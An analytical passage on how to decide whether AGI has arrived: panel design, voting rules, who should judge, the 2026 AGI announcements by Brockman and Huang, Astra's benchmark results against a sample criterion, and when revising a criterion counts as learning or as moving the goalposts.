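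A criterion with several parts, such as one that requires a system to be both general and autonomous, creates a further difficulty, which legal theorists call the doctrinal paradox.

| Member | General? | Autonomous? | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each part, the system passes both by two votes to one. If the panel votes on the conclusion, the system fails by two to one, even though the members' views are the same. The parties should choose the method before the hearing, since afterwards each side will prefer the one that gives it the result it wants. Voting on each part makes the reasons clearer and shows later readers which part was in doubt.

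A deadline matters more here than in most arbitrations because a developer may release several new generations of models before a typical case ends. The International Chamber of Commerce reported an average of 26 months for cases that reached a final award in 2020. Its fast-track procedure aims for six months, and a panel that already has an agreed test could probably decide in three. The contract also needs a default outcome in case the panel misses its deadline, chosen to avoid the more harmful error. Under a safety policy, the safeguards would apply, while a licence would usually stay in force.

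Members should give their probabilities simultaneously and then explain them. FDA committees used to vote one by one, which let later voters follow earlier ones, but they now vote simultaneously and state their reasons for the record. The panel should publish its reasons, removing only trade secrets and dangerous details, and include any dissent in the same document. Future panels can use a dissent to see where the criterion was unclear, and a member who has to sign one will find it harder to support a party without an argument.

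The contract must also state whether the panel's decision is binding, because a company that can overrule its own panel has hardly given up any power. FDA committees only advise the agency. Daval and colleagues (2023) found that the FDA approved the product after 97% of favourable votes, but refused approval after only 67% of unfavourable ones. In November 2020, no member of one committee endorsed the main evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA approved it the following June on different grounds, and three committee members resigned. An agency can have good reasons to overrule its advisers, such as evidence they did not consider.

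Finally, the losing party needs a limited right of appeal. American courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or evident bias. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that parties relying on the federal arbitration statute can't widen those grounds by contract. Parties who want serious mistakes about the evidence corrected therefore have to set up a second panel themselves. They can limit it to clear errors and give it 30 days, so that an appeal doesn't become a way to delay payment.

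### Experts, public bodies or the people affected

Even a well-designed panel of experts would be the wrong body to decide if someone else ought to have the authority. The case for experts is that non-specialists can easily get the facts wrong. Specialists had to work carefully to find faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and a public vote would not have found them. The main objection is that many of the people who understand the most advanced models work, or recently worked, for the companies that make them.

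Aguilera Briones argues that states should be able to challenge, certify against and revise the definitions of AGI they import, and should answer to the public for how they do it. Whoever controls the definition controls when someone can announce AGI's arrival, and an announcement can change share prices, regulation and national research plans. A definition can be correct even if its author profits from it, but it makes a poor public standard, like a safety rule written by the company it regulates.

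But governments have their own interests. Roll Call quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that sees AI as a race may be eager to announce its country's success, or reluctant to admit that a domestic company has crossed a line if the admission would slow the company down.

Those who favour giving affected people a say can reply that a mistake would mostly harm people other than experts and officials. If a declaration of AGI ends a training subsidy or changes employment law, the first people harmed will be those who lose their jobs or benefits. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". Expert approval alone would not meet that standard. But the quoted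 words don't give a number for either condition, and billions of people could claim to be affected.

Randomly chosen citizens can represent a large population if they have time to study the evidence. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen to reflect the population, heard from doctors and lawyers before recommending in 2017 that the country legalise abortion. In a referendum the following year, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly considered a moral and legal question, so its success is weaker evidence that citizens could judge a technical one.

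The three groups are suited to different parts of the decision. Experts are best at estimating the probability that a system meets a written criterion. The probability required to declare AGI depends on the harm from a false declaration and from a missed one, and machine learning experts have no special authority to weigh lost jobs against delayed safeguards. A public body can set this threshold after hearing from the people affected and before anyone knows the results. It also has to approve the definition of AGI, because experts who are free to choose the definition can change the decision without changing any of their estimates.

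## Applying or revising the criterion when results arrive

In September 2026 two executives announced AGI within four days of each other. Neither had agreed beforehand to a criterion or a judge, so people who wanted to assess their statements had to find the tests themselves.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman briefed reporters on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried reports that Brockman said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports his prediction that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to "about this time". AGI Society quotes him as saying, more firmly, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

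Brockman had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He thought Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

In the same interview, Brockman praised Alan Turing for noticing that "intelligent" had no clear definition and proposing a test instead. Brockman offered no such test for AGI. His evidence was mainly Astra's skill at operating a computer and its score on ARC-AGI-3, and he didn't say what result would have changed his mind.

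A claim about an "era" is especially hard to refute. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) compares it to saying that the smartphone era began with the first smartphone, which lacked many features of today's phones. If Astra turns out to have serious gaps, Brockman can reply that it only began the era.

Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI itself had declared AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company said Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the claim to Brockman. Bauschard wrote that OpenAI "did not officially declare" anything. Bauschard's reading fits Brockman's words best, because Brockman described a personal belief and left users to decide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". OpenAI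 therefore got much of the attention of a declaration without making a statement that anyone could check against its charter.

Jensen Huang wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with "400K GPUs coming online next". On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

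### What the speakers stood to gain

Brockman's remarks had no known effect on anyone's contractual rights, because the AGI clause was no longer in the Microsoft contract. But OpenAI still stood to benefit if customers believed Astra belonged to a new category, because it had raised the price so much. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports an increase of 83%. It also reports that two independent testing firms, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, saw no major advance, although Astra did well at agentic programming and made up fewer answers.

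In 2025 Nvidia, OpenAI's supplier, announced that OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, about $10 billion as each gigawatt came into use.

These interests affect how much a listener can learn from either statement, though they don't make either one false. Suppose Huang was 90% likely to announce AGI whether or not it had arrived. His announcement would then give a listener no reason to change their estimate of whether it had. Something close to this seems likely, because he had already announced AGI in March. A speaker can make an announcement more informative by publishing a criterion beforehand, since listeners then know what would have kept the speaker quiet.

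### How Astra compares with older tests

On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's 1950 paper. It used many tests because it found that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

Astra took some of the tests. It passed most clearly on ARC-AGI-3, with the harness that kept Astra's reasoning. OpenAI also published scores for mathematics, office software, web browsing and other skills. AGI Society treats these results as evidence about several parts of general intelligence, and doesn't claim that any of them settles the question.

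For other tests, the evidence comes from earlier GPT models. AGI Society puts Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test in this group. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something its designers can't explain by how they designed the machine. Selmer Bringsjord, who helped devise the test, said after Deep Blue's victory that the true test of a machine was creativity.

A newer model doesn't always do as well as an older one. GPT-4.5 did far better in a Turing test when it was instructed to play a character, and instructions that suit one model can make the next perform worse. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had spent much of the year writing instructions showing its models how to do things, and that many of these now made Astra perform worse. Anyone who wants a Turing-test result for Astra therefore has to run the test with Astra.

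AGI Society also notes that Astra hasn't been directly evaluated on some proposed dimensions of intelligence. Its survey of older proposals includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. A high score on office software doesn't show that a system could pass this test.

Matters became more complicated within days of the two statements, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalized it to verify it.

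AGI Society argues that this result is evidence about OpenAI's abilities as a company, but that one system's achievement isn't evidence about another system. Otherwise, a company could add up the successes of ten specialised models and call the total general. Astra therefore deserves credit for formalising the proof but not for discovering it. Critics have to follow the same rule. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Basil Halperin, who denies that AGI has arrived, describes spending three hours "babysitting" an AI as it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. That AI was GPT-5.6, so his experience provides little evidence about Astra.

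### How experts reacted

People who think AGI exists disagree about when it arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models, years before Astra. He told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. In Musser's account, generality is separate from level of ability, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the early language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On this view, Astra is a much better example of something that already existed, and Brockman's announcement came several years late. The research firm Forrester also accepts that AGI has arrived but has a low opinion of it, as the title *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* indicates.

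Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a real prediction, but a very safe one, because a single failure on any such task would confirm it. Even the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* got 2% to 4% of easy questions wrong on a single try. Most adults also fail at something that some eight-year-old finds trivial, such as speaking Finnish. To learn much about generality, Walsh would have to predict how often Astra fails on a fair sample of such tasks.

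Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, concluded that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. OpenAI has described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. Her objection is a good reason to withhold judgment rather than answer either "yes" or "no" with confidence. Lauscher, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Neues ChatGPT-Modell vorgestellt*, said that the model appeared to be powerful, but that OpenAI had published so few details that outside researchers could hardly assess it.

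Halperin looks for evidence of AGI in real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. If people expect to be much richer in future, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates rise. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so an economy that investors expected to grow by 10% a year would have real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021. He attributes part of that rise to spending on data centres, but Astra added little to it. He also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases.

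One advantage of interest rates is that nobody can train a model to score higher on them. But they measure what investors expect AI to do to the economy. A system could match people at most tasks even if regulation or a shortage of electricity kept growth low. Investors may also have expected Astra, so rates could have adjusted before its release. Rates are better evidence against a forecast of explosive growth than against a claim about what one model can do.

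### A sample commitment

The following commitment is a hypothetical example. It was written after Astra's results, so it shows how to apply a criterion but adds no evidence about AGI.

1. Claim: a single AI system can learn and do non-physical work about as well as skilled adults.
2. Measure: the six tests in the table below.
3. Threshold: the score given for each test. The system must reach all six.
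4. Test conditions: the same model takes every test. ARC-AGI-3 uses the standard harness. The developer may choose how long the model reasons. A developer's own score counts unless the keeper of the test disputes it within 30 days.
5. Date: the parties fixed these terms on 1 August 2026, and they expire at the end of 2028.
6. Adjudicator: three examiners with no financial ties to any developer. A national academy of sciences appoints them, and they rule within 60 days of a claim.
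7. Trigger: if a system meets the criterion, a charitable foundation will move half of its AI research budget into retraining workers.
8. Revision: the foundation may change the tests once a year, but only for systems released after the change.

Each test gets one of three verdicts: met, not met or untested. The results come from ARC Prize and from OpenAI figures listed by AGI Society.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's published result | Verdict |
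|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, private games | 85% | 62.7% | Not met |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 90% | 97.6% | Met |
| OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | 70% | 72.6% | Met |
| AutomationBench | 50% | 41.4% | Not met |
| GDPval | Outright wins in most comparisons, in at least 23 of 44 occupations | None | Untested |
| Recall, in a new session and without search, of material from a week earlier | 90% of questions | None found | Untested |

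The examiners would rule that Astra doesn't meet the criterion, because it fell short of two of the six thresholds. They wouldn't need the two missing results, since even perfect scores for both couldn't change the outcome.

Whether Astra meets the ARC-AGI-3 threshold depends on the harness. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%, but Astra used the adapter that the sample terms exclude. If the terms had allowed the adapter, Astra would have met this threshold but still failed overall because of its AutomationBench result.

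Astra passed OSWorld 2.0 by less than three points. If that test had 300 tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about five points either way, so Astra's true success rate could be below 70%. Under the sample terms, the score counts without adjustment for this error. OpenAI reports that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in its simulations, so Astra might have failed under a 30-minute limit.

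The missing GDPval result is the most awkward omission, because OpenAI built that test and it comes closest to measuring the charter's "economically valuable work". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that one of OpenAI's own economic benchmarks was missing, and an October article in EconoTimes identifies it as GDPval.

A sceptic may suspect that OpenAI left out a bad score. How strong that suspicion should be depends on how companies usually behave. Suppose good and bad results are equally likely at first, and that companies publish 90% of good results and 40% of bad ones. The chance that a missing result is good is then

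0.5 × 0.1/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

But GDPval needs paid experts to grade the work, so a company might skip it to save time or money. If companies publish only half of their good results, the same calculation gives about 45%, and the missing result is very weak evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figures are more accurate, so the examiners should record "untested". They could also require the result before considering any new claim from OpenAI.

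Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra is a successor to the model in the table, so the examiners can't use this result under the sample terms. The result still makes it seem less likely that the earlier model would unexpectedly succeed at most kinds of paid work.

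The rule for combining the tests matters as much as the thresholds. Astra met two, missed two and has no result for two, so its final total could be from two to four. If the terms required five or six passes, the verdict would be "not met". If they required three or four, it would be "untested", because it would depend on the missing results. If they required only two, it would be "met". An author who chose the required number of passes in September could therefore have produced any of the three verdicts without changing a score.

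### Whether dropping a passed test is learning or evasion

Suppose a later system passes all six tests but still obviously cannot do some ordinary job. The foundation will want to change its criterion, and its critics will accuse it of moving the goalposts.

The case for revising the criterion is that a pass can show that the test was a poor proxy. Deep Blue's victory, for example, showed that a machine could win at chess without general intelligence, so continuing to use chess as the test would have meant ignoring that evidence. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay written before Astra's release, compares such tests to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches them. It gives the example of a class discussing whether people can be friends with chatbots. One student, who had close friends they knew only through text, realised from the comparison that these friends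 would expect to meet if one of them travelled near the other. Nobody had thought to list meeting in person as part of friendship, because every human friend could do it.

The objection to this reasoning is that a critic can repeat it forever. Each time a system passes a test, the critic can claim to have held another requirement all along. No result could then count as evidence of AGI, so the tests would have no purpose.

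A calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that a system is general, and that a general system would pass a test 95% of the time. If the sceptic believed that only 5% of narrow systems could pass, then a pass should raise the 1% to

0.01 × 0.95/(0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%.

Now suppose the sceptic had doubts about the test, and thought it equally likely that 5% or 80% of narrow systems could pass. The average is 42.5%, and the same formula gives only about 2%. The sceptic has mainly learned that the test is a bad one, since the probability that 80% of narrow systems could pass it rises from 50% to about 93%. Staying close to the original 1% is therefore reasonable if the sceptic distrusted the test beforehand, but it would be evasive after calling the test decisive. Critics can show which position they hold by stating in advance how many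 narrow systems they expect to pass.

### A test for legitimate revision

*Summits and Goalposts* borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, between changes to a theory that predict new observations and changes that only fit known ones. Astronomers who believed everything circles the Earth made the second kind when they kept adding small circles, called epicycles, to each planet's path. Other astronomers made the first kind when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

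A similar standard for AGI has four conditions. A legitimate revision:

- explains the old result, with evidence other than the fact that a machine passed;
- makes new predictions that are risky, meaning that they could easily turn out to be false;
- applies only to later systems;
- leaves the old verdict on record, with the wording that produced it.

The explanation prevents circular reasoning. Someone who says only "It passed, so the test must be bad" is assuming that the system isn't general, while "It passed by searching through moves, and it can't explain the rules" gives a reason that others can check. The risky prediction makes it possible to prove the reviser wrong. Applying the change only to later systems stops people from choosing a new rule because of the verdict it gives on a system they have already seen. Keeping the record lets readers see how often someone has revised a criterion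 and in which direction.

A revision can meet all four conditions and still be mistaken. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led Galle to Neptune, proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He acted properly in both cases because he told astronomers where to look. They searched for Vulcan for decades and found nothing, and in 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity explained the orbit without it.

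Suppose the foundation in the sample commitment decides that ARC-AGI-3's standard harness is unfair because it discards the model's private reasoning. That could explain Astra's 62.7%, since the score rose sharply once the reasoning was kept. The foundation can then switch to the adapter and predict that models scoring above 85% with it will also score above 70% on the next set of unseen games. The new rule would cover systems released after the switch, and the record would still show that Astra failed under the original terms. If the foundation wants to judge Astra again, it should use games that Astra has never played, so that nobody knows the result when the rule changes.

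If the examiners had misread 62.7% as 26.7%, they should fix the record immediately, because correcting a misread result doesn't change the criterion.

### One critic and one promoter

Gary Marcus told Huang that he offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester replies by accusing Marcus of moving the goalposts, saying that he helped develop the Hendrycks definition but then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Forrester adds that some of those tasks look more like superintelligence.

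The dates don't support this account. Marcus and Brundage agreed on their list in December 2024, ten months before the Hendrycks definition appeared and about 20 months before Astra, so Marcus didn't write the tasks to deny Astra a success. He had no earlier pass to explain away, since Astra has no published score on the Hendrycks definition. GPT-5's score of 57% on that definition remains public. Marcus also made a risky prediction, because he loses the bet if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027.

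Forrester has a stronger case about the difficulty of the tasks, and Marcus's use of two standards is a problem. Suppose a system scores 100% on the Hendrycks definition but can do only seven of the ten tasks. Marcus could say it was or wasn't AGI, and either answer would be consistent with something he had signed. He could prevent this by saying now which standard takes priority.

Huang did much worse. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March, according to Roytburg, he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company and said it had arrived. In September he announced its arrival again, citing a different system and not mentioning the company. He didn't explain why he was announcing it a second time, or whether the March systems still counted. His only prediction was about chips, and he applied whatever standard he then had in mind to a model whose results were already public. The March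 statement is still available only because Fridman published it.

By Huang's own definition, the September verdict should have been "untested". The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that it remained "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent alone, had done it. Huang could have made a legitimate revision by explaining what the March systems had lacked and naming a result that would prove him wrong. For example, he could have predicted that by the end of 2027 an AI agent would found a company and grow it to a value of $1 billion without human staff.
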